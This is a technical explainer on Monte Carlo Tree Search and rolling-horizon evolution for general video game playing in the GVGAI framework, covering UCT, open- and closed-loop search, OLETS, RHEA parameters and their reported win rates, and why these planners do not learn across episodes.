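# Simulation-based planning and learning across episodes: what Monte Carlo Tree Search and rolling-horizon evolution can and cannot do

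## Planning by simulation and learning from experience

Simulation-based planning is a family of methods in which a computer program chooses its actions by simulating their results. Before each move, the program runs a simulator of its task forward from the present situation many times, with different sequences of actions, and then makes the move that led to the best simulated results. Games researchers also call this statistical forward planning. *Rolling Horizon NEAT for General Video Game Playing* (Perez-Liebana, Alam and Gaina, 2020) applies the term to both tree search, mostly Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures, and rolling-horizon evolution (RHEA), which evolves short sequences of actions.

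Monte Carlo Tree Search and rolling-horizon evolution can play a game that is new to them without training. In their basic form, they discard their simulation results, so they play the hundredth game no better than the first. Learning methods tend to be nearly useless at first but improve with practice.

### States, actions, rewards

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that learn from reward. The program that acts is the agent. At every time step the task is in some state, which in a video game means the position of each object, the score, and whatever the player is carrying. The agent picks an action, and the task moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The same action in the same state can have different results by chance. An episode is one complete play, from the start to a win, a loss or a time limit.

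What the agent should maximise is the total reward over the episode, and it is common to count later rewards for somewhat less. If r₁ is the reward on the next move, r₂ the reward on the move after that, and so on, the total is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives on the 22nd move contributes 0.95²¹, or about 0.34.

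A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A value function maps each state to the total G that the agent can expect from that state onward under its policy. Value and reward often differ. Picking up a key may give no reward, yet the state of holding the key has a high value if the agent can use it later to open a door that gives one.

With these terms the two ways of acting well are easy to state. A planner computes its action afresh from the current state s, a forward model M (a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state and reward), a simulation budget B and some random numbers ξ:

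a = f(s, M, B, ξ)

A learner computes its action from the state and a set of stored numbers θ, often the weights of a neural network, and it changes θ in the light of what happened:

a = π(s; θ)

A planner needs a simulator and time to run it at every move, while a learner needs neither when it acts but must first train on many episodes. The two approaches can be combined, since a planner can use a learned value function and a learner can learn the simulator that a planner needs.

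### The test bed

The main test bed for simulation-based planning on unfamiliar games is General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a framework and competition built on small two-dimensional video games. Its organisers were reacting to contests that used a single game. Perez-Liebana's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the framework, gives the example of the Simulated Car Racing Competition. Entrants' lap times improved over more than five years, but their programs came to rely on engineering specific to that game, and it became harder to transfer anything from them to other problems. GVGAI therefore ranks entries on games the entrants have not seen.

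This requires a steady supply of new games and an easy way to make them. GVGAI uses the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Schaul's *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning* presented in 2013. A VGDL game is a text file with four blocks. The first maps the characters in a separate level file to objects, the second lists the types of object, the third defines what happens when two objects collide, and the fourth gives the conditions under which the game ends. Schaul's imitation of *The Legend of Zelda* takes 26 lines. When the player's character touches the key, it turns into a second type of character that has the key. The goal blocks the first type and disappears when the second touches it. The player wins when no goal is left and loses when killed by a monster. Perez-Liebana's *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework* reports that by July 2019 the collection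 held 140 single-player and 60 two-player games, each with five levels.

The agent never sees this file. At each time step, or tick, it receives the score, the time, the legal actions, its own position and health, a log of past collisions, and a list of the visible objects. Each object has an integer for its type and a broad category such as "resource" or "portal", but nothing in the data identifies type 4 as a key. *General Video Game AI*, by the organisers Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues (2016), contrasts this with General Game Playing, an older competition run from Stanford University in which agents receive the full rules in a logical language and have at least a second for each move.

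This matters more than it may seem to. Given readable rules, a program could start from the winning condition and work backwards: the goal has to vanish, only a character with a key makes it vanish, so fetch the key. A GVGAI agent has no text to work backwards from. It can only try actions and look at the results. (A recent reuse of the engine takes the other course. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) tests language models on 118 of the games and puts the rules into the prompt in plain words, so its scores measure something different from those of the original agents.)

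In the planning track, the agent can try actions without affecting the real game. The framework supplies a forward model through two functions. One copies the current state exactly, and the other advances a state by one step under a chosen action. Most of the games involve chance, so advancing the same state with the same action may produce a different result each time. In a typical simulation, the agent copies the state, advances the copy ten times, records the score and whether the game ended, and discards the copy.

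The learning track gives agents no forward model, so they have to improve by playing the real game repeatedly. Liu's *Learning in GVGAI* describes the track's two editions, held in 2017 and 2018, whose rules differed a good deal.

| | Planning track | Learning track, 2017 | Learning track, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model | Yes | No | No |
| Time per move | 40 ms | 40 ms | 100 ms |
| Practice on the game used for ranking | None | 5 minutes on three levels | Unlimited, on two levels |
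| Ranking | Unseen games | Two unseen levels of each game | Three unseen levels of each game |

In the planning track, an agent has one second to set up before play begins. During play, an agent that answers after 40 ms but within 50 ms forfeits its move, and one that takes longer than 50 ms is disqualified. Any game still running after 2,000 ticks counts as a loss.

Perez-Liebana and Gaina report in *Planning in GVGAI* that MCTS makes an average of 480 forward-model calls in 40 ms across the collection, enough for 48 simulations of ten steps. Over a full-length episode, this comes to 960,000 simulated steps.

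In the 2017 learning track, an episode could last 1,000 ticks by default, so an agent that used all of its 40 ms on every tick would spend 40 seconds on a full episode and fit only seven into its five minutes. Agents that acted faster or aborted episodes could fit in more. Liu judged that no entry performed reasonably, and the organisers relaxed the rules. But they published the three games for the 2018 edition in advance, so the track tested whether agents could cope with new levels of a familiar game and no longer tested them on unfamiliar games.

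Neither track gives agents both a forward model and a practice phase on the game they are scored on, so evidence about agents that both simulate and learn from earlier play has to come largely from elsewhere. The agents in GVGAI's rankings are also several years old. The project page, *General Video Game Artificial Intelligence (GVGAI)*, dates the project from 2013 to 2019.

### A key, a door and ten steps of lookahead

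An invented level, simpler than Schaul's Zelda, shows the disadvantage of forgetting. The player stands on a grid and has five actions: left, right, up, down, and "use", the all-purpose button in GVGAI games, which doesn't help here. A key lies 8 moves away, and a door lies 14 moves beyond the key. Pits on some cells kill the player and end the episode. Walking into the door with the key wins the episode and gives a reward of 1, the only reward in the level. The pits don't move, and the level is identical in every episode.

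Suppose a planner with a horizon of 10 steps, the same as GVGAI's sample MCTS agent, plays this level. It rates the last state of each simulation as the sample agents do, giving a huge bonus for a win, a huge penalty for a loss, and the current score otherwise.

The shortest route to the reward takes 22 moves. From the starting cell, ten simulated steps are enough to reach the key and go two cells further, and a few of the simulations may well do so, but they score 0, the same as a simulation that walks in a circle. The only differences the planner can detect are deaths, so it avoids the pits and chooses arbitrarily among the safe moves. The door first comes within the horizon when ten moves remain, after the player has picked up the key and gone four cells in the right direction, and the player can get that far only by luck. A faster computer would not help, because even simulating all 5¹⁰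 (about 9.8 million) sequences of ten actions from the starting cell would not produce a single win.

Suppose the planner wins its first episode by luck. The second episode begins in the same state, with the same forward model and the same budget. In the formula a = f(s, M, B, ξ), only the random numbers ξ have changed, and they carry no information about the first episode. The chance of winning, p, is therefore the same in every episode. If p is 2%, a hundred episodes have about an 87% chance of including at least one win. Someone who records only whether the agent ever solved the level could mistake that win for progress, but the agent's chance of winning the next episode is still 2%.

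A planner can instead keep a value function from earlier play. If γ = 0.95 and the function gives the accurate value of every state under a policy that follows the shortest safe route, the starting state is worth 0.34. The state in which the player has just picked up the key is worth 0.51, and the value keeps rising with each correct step until it reaches 1 on the cell next to the door. A simulation that ends with the player holding the key now scores higher than one in which the player walks in a circle. The planner would no longer need ten steps, because one step of lookahead is enough to show which neighbouring state is worth more. The hard part is learning these values from a game that the agent has hardly ever won.

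### What an agent could carry to the next episode

A value function is one candidate among several.

- A forward model. In GVGAI's planning track the framework supplies it, so there is nothing to store. Elsewhere the agent would have to infer it from play, for instance that touching a certain object changes what the door does. Such knowledge can transfer to new levels, where the pits are in other places but still kill. A model doesn't pick actions by itself, though, and a planner with a perfect one and a ten-step horizon is exactly the planner that got lost above.
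- A value function. It condenses what lies beyond the horizon into one number per state, so that a short search can act as if it were a long one.
- A policy. It stores the choice itself (go left here, go up there) and needs no simulation at the moment of acting. It can also tell a planner which actions to simulate first.
- Search settings, such as the horizon. On the key-and-door level, raising the horizon from 10 to 22 brings the door within reach of the very first search. The price is that 480 forward-model calls now pay for 21 full simulations where they used to pay for 48. Some competitors did carry settings over from earlier games: a champion of the two-player planning track tuned two parameters in advance on the public training games, as Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, report.
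- Recorded memories. The crudest is the list of 22 actions that won last time. Replaying it works here because nothing on the level moves, and with wandering monsters it would soon fail. A more robust record is a table of which collisions have raised the score. One MCTS variant that Perez-Liebana and Gaina describe builds such a table from its simulations while it plays, and uses it to favour objects that have paid off or that it has not yet touched.

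The basic planners keep none of these. The framework supplies their forward model anew each time, and the programmer chooses their settings. They don't even keep their search results from one tick to the next. On every move, basic MCTS starts with a single-node tree and basic RHEA starts with random action sequences.

Common extensions let both algorithms reuse some of their work from one tick to the next. MCTS can keep the part of its tree below the action it has just played. RHEA can drop the first action from each of its sequences, add a random one at the end, and continue evolving from there. Perez-Liebana and colleagues tested a relative of RHEA that evolves small neural networks instead of action sequences. Keeping the networks between ticks raised its average win rate over 20 games from 15.5% to 30.5%. The standard errors are 6 to 8 points because the games differ so much, but others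 have also found that reusing earlier work helps RHEA itself.

All of this saving happens within a single episode. A retained tree or action sequence describes the next few moves from the player's current position, so it is of little use back at the starting cell. The GVGAI software also separates planning within an episode from learning across episodes. In the planning track, it constructs the agent just before a game starts. In the learning track, it constructs the agent once per game and keeps it through all the practice episodes and the test, so anything the agent has stored is still available in the next episode.

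## How Monte Carlo Tree Search chooses an action

Monte Carlo Tree Search grew out of attempts to make computers play Go. Chess programs look several moves ahead and rate the positions they reach with a formula built on expert knowledge, but nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go. Some programmers instead rated a position by playing many random games from it and averaging the results.

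Averaging the results of random play can misjudge a move, however many simulations are run. Suppose a move leaves the player with five follow-ups, one of which wins while the other four lose. Random play wins one time in five, so the move scores 0.2, yet a player who knows the right follow-up wins every time. MCTS addresses this by recording its simulations in a tree and steering later ones towards the follow-ups that have done well.

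Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) described Crazy Stone, a Go program that used Monte Carlo Tree Search and won a tournament against other programs on the small 9×9 board. In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* introduced UCT ("UCB applied to trees"), the selection rule that became standard. UCT applies UCB1, an existing rule for dividing trials among uncertain options, to tree search.

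### Four steps, repeated

The root of the tree represents the current state, each branch an action, and each node below the root the situation after the actions that lead to it. Each node stores the number of simulations that have passed through it and the sum of their results. For each decision, the program starts with only the root and repeats four steps until its simulation budget runs out.

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program moves down the tree, picking an action at each node by a formula that weighs past results against the number of tries. It stops at a node with an action it has not yet tried.
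2. Expansion. It takes an untried action and adds a node for the outcome.
3. Rollout. From the new node it plays on, usually at random, until the game ends or the simulation reaches a fixed depth, and it scores the final state.
4. Backup. It adds this score to the total, and one to the count, of every node on the path back to the root.

One pass through the four steps is an iteration. The program can stop after any iteration and still have a move to play, which suits games with a time limit.

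The average at a node approaches the value of the best follow-up only gradually, as more of the simulations take that follow-up. Backing up the maximum value among the follow-ups instead gives an overestimate when there are few simulations per move, because the move that looks best is usually just the one with the luckiest results. Coulom compared the two methods on 1,500 Go positions, using a longer search of each position as the reference. After 128 simulations, the average was too low by 3.3 points of Go score and the maximum was too high by 37. After 262,144 simulations, both were within 0.6 of a point. Crazy Stone used a blend of the two, while standard UCT backs up the average.

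### The UCT formula

Kocsis and Szepesvári treat the choice at each node as a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that have had too few plays to judge. At a node for state s, UCT picks the action a with the highest score U:

U(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

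Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that took action a from s, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through s, N(s, a) is the number of those that took a, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c sets how strongly the rule favours rarely tried actions. The program tries each action once before applying the formula, which would otherwise divide by zero.

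Take c = √2 and a node with 25 visits in total. Action A has an average of 0.6 after 20 visits, and action B has an average of 0.5 after 5. Since ln 25 is about 3.22, the scores are

A: 0.6 + 1.414 × √(3.22 / 20) ≈ 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17

B: 0.5 + 1.414 × √(3.22 / 5) ≈ 0.5 + 1.13 = 1.63

The next simulation takes B, despite its lower average. If B's average stayed at 0.5, the search would visit B ten times in a row before returning to A.

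Both scores are above 1, although no average can be. The value √2 comes from a very conservative statistical bound. For independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that an action's true average lies above its score is at most N(s)⁻⁴, which is less than three in a million when N(s) is 25. For an action with only five visits, this makes the bonus larger than the whole range of possible results. With few simulations, UCT therefore spreads them almost evenly across the actions.

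When the search budget runs out, the program plays one real move, usually the root action with the most visits or the one with the highest average reward. When visit counts are large, choosing by visits is safer, since a high average may come from a few lucky simulations.

Coulom noticed that bandit problems differ from the problem of choosing a move by simulation. A gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, so bandit rules keep such plays rare. Simulating a bad move only takes time, and the goal at the root is to make a good final choice. Domshlak and Feldman later argued in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best fit for choosing moves during play, even though most of the recent successes of Monte Carlo planning had used it.

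### Thirty iterations in 40 milliseconds

GVGAI's sample MCTS agent uses this formula with c = √2 and plays the most visited action. Random play rarely reaches the end of a game in the time available, so the agent stops each simulation ten steps from the root and scores the state it has reached. According to Soemers, Sironi and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing*, the agent adds 10,000,000 points to the game score for a win and subtracts the same amount for a loss. It rescales the totals to between 0 and 1 before applying the formula.

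Nelson found in *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus* that 40 ms allows about 30 iterations on average. The number varies considerably with the game and the computer, which may be why it is lower than the 48 iterations implied by Perez-Liebana and Gaina's count of forward-model calls.

Thirty iterations make a very small tree, because each adds one node. In a game with five actions, the first five iterations try each action once. If the remaining 25 spread evenly, they give each of those five nodes five children. The spread is close to even. If one action's average stays at 0.6 and the other four stay at 0.5, the better action gets only about seven of the 30 visits. So the tree covers two moves, and random actions fill the other eight steps.

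The agent's estimate of an action is thus largely an estimate of how well a random player would do after taking it, which can be badly misleading. In the game *Frogs*, the player has to cross a road full of trucks that are easy to dodge, but a random player often walks into them. One death in ten simulations lowers an action's average by a million, more than any ordinary difference in score can offset. Soemers and colleagues explain that MCTS may therefore stay back from the road until time runs out, which counts as a loss.

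One remedy is to try the alternatives to the last action when a rollout ends in a loss, and back up the best result. Across 60 games, this raised the win rate from 30.0% to 33.3%, although in *Frogs* the extra work roughly halved the number of simulations.

In other games, the simulations lead to no deaths or points, as at the start of the key-and-door level. Q is then the same for every action, so the visits spread evenly and the agent moves more or less at random. Soemers and colleagues describe this as an important problem in GVGAI.

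A few games run so slowly that the agent completes fewer simulations than it has actions, so it may die in a way that one step of lookahead would have revealed. Soemers and colleagues added a check of every action before the tree search begins, dropping any that led to more immediate losses than the safest one. The agent survived longer, with the share of lost games that ended before the time limit falling from 56.7% to 51.0%, but its win rate did not improve.

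Settings also affect performance. The MCTS agent that Soemers and colleagues used as their baseline won 31.0% of its games, against 26.5% for a sample agent from the framework. The baseline used c = 0.6, which would give action B in the worked example six visits in a row instead of ten. It also played the action with the highest average, which makes sense when visit counts are nearly equal. It differed from the sample agent in several other ways, including longer simulations, so the higher win rate can't be credited to any one difference.

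### Storing states or storing actions

Many GVGAI games involve chance, which affects what a tree node should store. In a closed-loop tree, each node stores a game state. The sample agent in the first GVGAI contest used this kind of tree. When it added a node, it advanced the game once, stored the resulting state, and started every later simulation through that node from the stored state.

Suppose stepping right gets the agent killed by a monster one time in ten. The agent will usually store a safe state, and its later simulations for that decision will never show the danger in that step. If it stores a death instead, stepping right will look hopeless however many more simulations it runs. Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues call this effect deceptive in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*.

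An open-loop tree stores only statistics about actions. A node stands for a sequence such as "right, then up", and the program replays that sequence from the root with fresh chance events in every simulation. After 20 tries of stepping right, about two will have ended in death, and the average reflects this. Replaying takes extra forward-model calls, but only one or two out of ten in a tree two moves deep. In games without chance, the two kinds of tree give the same estimates, since the same actions always lead to the same state.

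Open-loop search can underestimate an action because it combines different outcomes in one node. Suppose the player waits for one step while a monster moves left or right with equal probability, and the player then survives only by stepping the other way. A player who watches the monster always survives. But the open-loop node after "wait" combines both cases, so "step left" and "step right" each have an estimated survival rate of 50%, and waiting looks much more dangerous than it is.

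UCT, as Kocsis and Szepesvári define it, avoids both errors because it draws a new outcome every time and keeps separate statistics for each state it reaches. But thirty simulations spread over so many nodes would leave hardly any with more than one visit. GVGAI researchers mostly used open-loop search instead. In *Open Loop Search for General Video Game Playing*, Perez Liebana, Dieskau and colleagues (2015) tested an open-loop tree search on the framework alongside rolling-horizon evolution, which is also open-loop because it evolves sequences of actions.

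### OLETS

The winner of the first GVGAI contest, in 2014, was Adrien Couëtoux's Open Loop Expectimax Tree Search (OLETS). It has no rollouts. Each iteration ends at the node it has just added, and the game score there is the result. In place of the average Q, OLETS gives each node n a value r that depends on its best child:

r(n) = R(n)/N(n) + (1 − E(n)/N(n)) × max r(child)

N(n) is the number of simulations that have passed through n, E(n) is the number that ended there, and R(n) is the total score of those that ended there. (The published pseudocode gives the second weight as (1 − E(n))/N(n), which is presumably a misprint because it could never be positive.) Selection otherwise follows the UCT formula with c = 1.

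Suppose 11 simulations have passed through a node. One ended there with a score of 0, five went on to a child worth 1, and five went on to a child worth 0. The plain average is 5/11, or 0.45, while r is 10/11, or 0.91, so a promising line of play raises the value at the root after fewer simulations. Coulom's measurements suggest that taking a maximum over so few simulations is risky, but the noise in Crazy Stone came from random games played to the end. OLETS has no random rollouts, which is probably why taking the maximum doesn't hurt it.

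Couëtoux also added a small penalty for returning to a state visited in the last n steps, which worked well with n between 10 and 30. The penalty pushes the player towards unexplored parts of the level when nothing else distinguishes the actions.

The contest's final ranking used ten unseen games, with five levels each and ten plays of each level. OLETS won 256 of the 500 plays, while the sample MCTS agent came third with 158 wins. Perez and colleagues link the gap to the sample agent's stored states. This is plausible, but the agents also differ in their rollouts, their backup rule and the penalty for revisiting, so the effect of each difference can't be isolated from the contest results. The runner-up, JinJerry, won 216 plays with a tree only one move deep and a more elaborate formula for scoring states. At this budget, a better way of scoring states may help more than a deeper tree.

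OLETS remained competitive for years, and Perez-Liebana and colleagues list it as the winner of the two-player planning track in 2018. It handles delayed reward poorly because, without rollouts, it simulates only as far as its tree extends. The calls it saves allow about 110 iterations, compared with the sample agent's 30, but if the tree grew evenly, this would take it only three moves ahead. It did very badly in *Camel Race*, where the reward arrives many steps after the actions that earn it. Couëtoux regarded the absence of learning as OLETS's biggest weakness.

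### Keeping the tree between moves

When MCTS keeps the part of its tree below the action it has just played, the node for that action becomes the new root and keeps its counts and totals. In a game with chance, these statistics are partly out of date, because they cover every state the action might have produced and the agent now knows which one it did produce. Soemers and colleagues therefore multiply all the kept counts and totals by a decay factor between 0 and 1 before the new search starts. A factor of 1 keeps everything, and a factor of 0 keeps only the shape of the tree. They tried six factors over 60 games, and three of them (0.4, 0.6 and 1) raised the win rate significantly above the 30.0% of the same agent without reuse. The results show no obvious trend, so it's hard to say which factor is best.

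The gain is probably limited because few simulations carry over. If 30 simulations spread almost evenly over five actions, the chosen action has about seven of them. Keeping the chosen action's simulations at every move, without decay, raises the total at the root from 30 to just under 40. The kept simulations also reach slightly less far ahead, since they stopped ten steps from the old root, which is only nine steps from the new one.

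The kept tree does not help in the next episode, and even an agent that saved every tree would gain little. Backup carries a result only as far as the root of the current tree, and no other step in MCTS passes the real outcome of an episode back to the early decisions that led to it. If a planner with a ten-step horizon happens to win the key-and-door level, only the trees from the last ten moves can contain the win. The tree from the starting cell contains only zeros and a few deaths, so reloading it for the next episode would add no information about the door.

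Chong-U Lim, an entrant in the 2014 contest, tried saving what his agent had learned. The agent used its forward model to fill a table with the estimated value of each action in each state, and Lim experimented with storing these tables between games. In an account included by Perez and colleagues, he says he gave up because loading a table took longer than the permitted start-up time and each table would have fitted only one level of one game.

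### What the convergence guarantee covers

Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem applies to tasks that last a fixed number of steps, D, with rewards between 0 and 1, when the exploration bonus is multiplied by D. As the number of simulations from the root, n, grows, the error in the root's expected average shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/n, up to a constant factor, and the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root goes to zero. The paper only sketches the proof.

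Evenly spread random simulations have no such guarantee. In experiments on artificial two-player games, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that this method's error rate levelled off at a significant value, while UCT's went to zero. With B actions per move and games D moves long, UCT needed on the order of B^(D/2) simulations. For five actions and ten steps, that formula gives 3,125, about a hundred times what a GVGAI agent gets, though it may not apply to single-player games.

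The theorem gives no useful figure for a realistic number of simulations. Its bound on the probability of a wrong choice after n simulations is proportional to n^(−x), where x = (ρ/2)(Δ/36)², Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the next best, and ρ is an unspecified positive constant. If Δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, halving the bound takes 2^259,200 times as many simulations. UCT did far better than that in the experiments, but in the worst case it can need an astronomical number of simulations.

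The guarantee also applies only to the task that the agent simulates. If a planner stops after ten steps and reads the score, its task is to get the best score within ten steps. At the start of the key-and-door level, every move that avoids the pits is equally good by that standard, so the planner can behave exactly as the theorem guarantees and never find the door. The theorem also doesn't cover a closed-loop tree that stores one sampled state per node. In a game with chance, running more simulations would make such a tree's estimates converge, but possibly to a wrong value.

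n counts the simulations run for a single decision, so in basic MCTS it resets to zero at every move, no matter how many episodes the agent has played.

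## How rolling-horizon evolution chooses an action

Rolling-horizon evolution stores the whole sequence of actions from each simulation, whereas MCTS stores only the first few. It treats a list of, say, ten actions as one candidate plan, simulates it, and uses the rest of its computing budget to try to improve on the best plans so far. *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (Gaina, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to a 2013 paper by Perez and others.

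### One generation by hand

The algorithm's two main settings are the population size P, which is the number of sequences it holds at once, and the sequence length L, which is also its horizon. A basic version does the following at every move.

1. It creates P sequences of L random actions.
2. It simulates each sequence from the current state. The fitness of a sequence is the game score in the final state, or a large bonus for a win or penalty for a loss.
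3. It copies the fittest sequence into the next generation and fills the other places with children. To choose each parent, it draws two sequences at random and takes the fitter one. Crossover builds the child by taking each action from either parent with equal probability, and mutation then replaces one action at random.
4. It simulates the children and repeats step 3 until the budget runs out.
5. It plays the first action of the fittest sequence and discards everything else.

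Suppose a player stands at (0, 0) on a grid, with one-point coins at (2, 0) and (2, 2) and a pit at (0, 2). If P = 4 and L = 4, the first generation might look like this.

| | Sequence | Result | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, right, down, left | Collects the coin at (2, 0) | 1 |
| B | up, right, up, up | Collects nothing | 0 |
| C | left, up, right, right | Collects nothing | 0 |
| D | up, up, left, down | Falls into the pit | Large penalty |

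The algorithm copies A unchanged into the next generation. For the first child, suppose it draws A and C and picks A, then draws B and D and picks B. Crossover happens to take the third action from B and the others from A, which gives "right, right, up, left". Mutation changes the last action to "up". The child now collects both coins, so its fitness is 2. Two more children complete the generation. If neither does better and the budget runs out, the agent moves right and discards the other three actions.

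Changing the first action of this best plan from "right" to "up" produces sequence B, which collects nothing because every later action now starts from a different cell. An action that is good in one sequence may therefore be useless in another, which makes action sequences awkward to evolve.

Engineers call this loop model predictive control. *Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* (Liu, Pérez-Liébana and Lucas, 2016) describes it as common in industry, where a controller works out the best inputs for a forecast period, applies only the first, and repeats the process with new observations. RHEA follows the same loop and uses an evolutionary algorithm for the optimisation.

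Liu and colleagues also extended rolling-horizon evolution to two players by evolving a second population for the opponent and testing each side's sequences against the other's. In a simple spaceship duel, this agent took 76% of the available points against five other programs, while MCTS took 68%. The two agents did equally well against each other, although the MCTS agent assumed that its opponent moved at random.

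### How much does evolution contribute?

In *Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters in General Video Game Playing*, Gaina, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried 49 combinations of P and L on 20 GVGAI games, ten of which involve chance. Each agent had 480 forward-model calls per move and played each game 100 times. These are some of the average win rates, in percent.

| | L = 6 | L = 10 | L = 14 | L = 20 |
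|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 1 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 33.2 |
| P = 5 | 42.6 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 46.1 |
| P = 10 | 42.3 | 44.1 | 45.1 | 46.8 |
| P = 20 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 47.5 |

GVGAI's open-loop MCTS agent won 41.5% of its games with the same number of calls and a ten-step horizon. So RHEA beat MCTS on average once its population was large enough.

But with a large population, the agent does little evolving. It can simulate 480 divided by L sequences, whatever the population size, which is 24 when L = 20. When P = 1, the agent starts with one random sequence and uses the other 23 simulations for mutated copies. When P = 20, the first 20 sequences are random and only four are children. In the right-hand column of the table, the win rate rises as the agent does less evolving.

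At P = 24 and L = 20, no evolution takes place. The agent simulates 24 random sequences and plays the first action of the best one. This random search won 46.6% of its plays, and none of the 49 combinations of P and L clearly beat it. Each average is based on 2,000 plays, so differences of about one percentage point could be chance.

One likely reason is that the agent plays only the first action of a sequence, and a single mutation in a sequence of 20 actions changes that action only one time in 20. Most mutated copies therefore keep the same first action and differ only in a later one. By contrast, in a game with five actions, 24 random sequences try each first action about five times.

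A larger budget made little difference. With 1,920 calls, the agent with P = 24 could evolve its population for four generations, and it won 48.3% of its games. In her doctoral thesis, *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms in General Video Game Playing*, Gaina (2021) gave pure random search the same budget and sequence length, and it won 48.6%.

The averages combine games with very different results. In *Chopper*, raising P from 1 to 20 raised the win rate from 29% to 98%. In *Plaque Attack* with P = 1, the win rate rose from 68% to 83% and then fell to 55% as the sequences grew longer. With P = 5, it rose steadily from 79% to 97% as the sequences grew longer. A longer sequence lets the agent look further ahead, but each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences by up to five, and the agent can simulate fewer of them.

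### Additions to the basic algorithm

Researchers have tried to get more out of the same budget in several ways.

With the shift buffer extension, RHEA keeps its sequences for the next move, dropping the first action of each and adding a random one at the end. In the coin example, the best plan then begins "right, up, up" and still collects both coins. Some of what the buffer keeps is out of date, however. Sequence C then begins "up, right, right", but RHEA evolved those moves for a player who had gone left, and they now start two cells further right.

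Rolling-horizon evolution can add rollouts, a technique borrowed from MCTS. After simulating a sequence, the agent plays random actions from the final state for some steps, usually repeats this several times, and uses the average result as the sequence's fitness. This extends the horizon and gives some idea of how safe the final state is. However, with L = 14 and five rollouts of seven steps, one evaluation takes 49 calls instead of 14, so 900 calls allow 18 evaluations instead of 64.

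A statistical tree stores the fitness of every simulated sequence at the nodes for its actions, much as MCTS does. The agent then plays the root action with the best fitness statistics, so one lucky sequence is less likely to decide the move.

Lucas and Perez-Liebana compare these additions in *RHEA Enhancements for GVGP*, on the same 20 games with 900 calls per move. The shift buffer was the best single change to the evolutionary process, and the tree ranked in the middle. The worst was a mutation rule that used the UCB formula to decide which action to change and what to change it to. They attribute its poor result to the dependence between actions shown in the coin example. The rule rates each position separately, but the value of an action depends on the ones before it.

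Adding rollouts improved every variant. The best agent, with P = 10 and L = 14, combined rollouts with the shift buffer and won 42.1% of its games, against 41.3% for MCTS. Both additions helped more at smaller values of P and L. It's hard to say how much they add at P = 10 and L = 14, because the per-game results in Gaina's thesis give basic RHEA a higher average win rate, 45.3%, with the same settings, budget and games.

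Galván, Gorshkova and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Tree-based Population Seeding for Rolling Horizon EAs*, found no gain in wins from the shift buffer. Over 4,000 plays each, RHEA with the buffer won 45.9% and basic RHEA won 46.8%. This only partly conflicts with the earlier result. Lucas and Perez-Liebana found that the buffer mainly raised scores, with higher win rates only at small settings. Galván and colleagues tested only P = 10 and L = 14, and they also found significantly higher scores with the buffer in five games.

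The two studies disagree about the statistical tree, which won 48.4% in Galván and colleagues' tests. Their version kept the relevant part of the tree after each move, while the other study's version did so only when combined with the shift buffer, which may explain the difference. Their win rate was highest, at 49.7%, when they also used the tree to generate the next starting population.

Rolling-horizon evolution can be seeded with another planner's output instead of starting from random action sequences. Gaina, Lucas and Pérez-Liébana (2017) tried two sources in *Population Seeding Techniques for Rolling Horizon Evolution in General Video Game Playing*. One picks the best-scoring action at each step, and the other runs MCTS for half the budget and follows its most visited actions. Each produces one sequence, and the rest of the population consists of mutated copies of it.

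With P = 1 and L = 6, MCTS seeding raised the win rate in *Chopper* from 26% to 100%, and the average over all 20 games from about 31% to 41%. With P = 20 and L = 20, it lowered the average from about 46% to 42%. Twenty variations on one plan are much less varied than twenty random plans. With the same settings, the step-by-step seed lowered the win rate in *Chopper* far more, from 98% to 13%. MCTS seeds also carry over the weaknesses of MCTS. In *Escape*, a puzzle game that MCTS hardly ever wins, they reduced the win rate from 15% to zero even at the smallest settings.

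In *An Improved Rolling Horizon Evolution Algorithm with Shift Buffer*, Santos, Bernardino and Hauck combined the buffer with a one-step check of every available action and a rule against redundant moves. According to Galván and colleagues, the combination did better overall than the buffer alone.

### Tuning for one game at a time

By 2020, RHEA had too many optional parts for anyone to test every combination. That year, Gaina and colleagues put these parts into one agent with 18 settings and about 400 million possible configurations. One option changes L during play according to how much the simulated results vary. For each of the 20 games, an automatic optimiser tried 1,500 configurations, starting from the best one already known for that game.

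The win rate rose from 11% to 41% in *Camel Race* and from 65% to 84% in *Sea Quest*. It fell from 46% to 32% in *Escape* and from 37.5% to 25% in *Modality*, another puzzle game. It stayed at or near zero in *Dig Dug*, *Lemmings* and *Roguelike*.

The falls are probably due to noise. The optimiser scored each configuration on five plays, one on each level. A configuration that wins 32% of the time will win at least four plays out of five about 4% of the time, so with 1,500 attempts some mediocre configurations are bound to look excellent.

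Some settings worked well in almost every game. The shift buffer and rollouts each helped in 17 games, and long sequences and large populations were better in most. Other choices depended on the game, often for obvious reasons. Holding each action for several ticks helped in *Camel Race*, where the player races across a large, mostly empty level. Doing nothing between decisions helped in *Wait for Breakfast*, where the player has to wait for a waiter.

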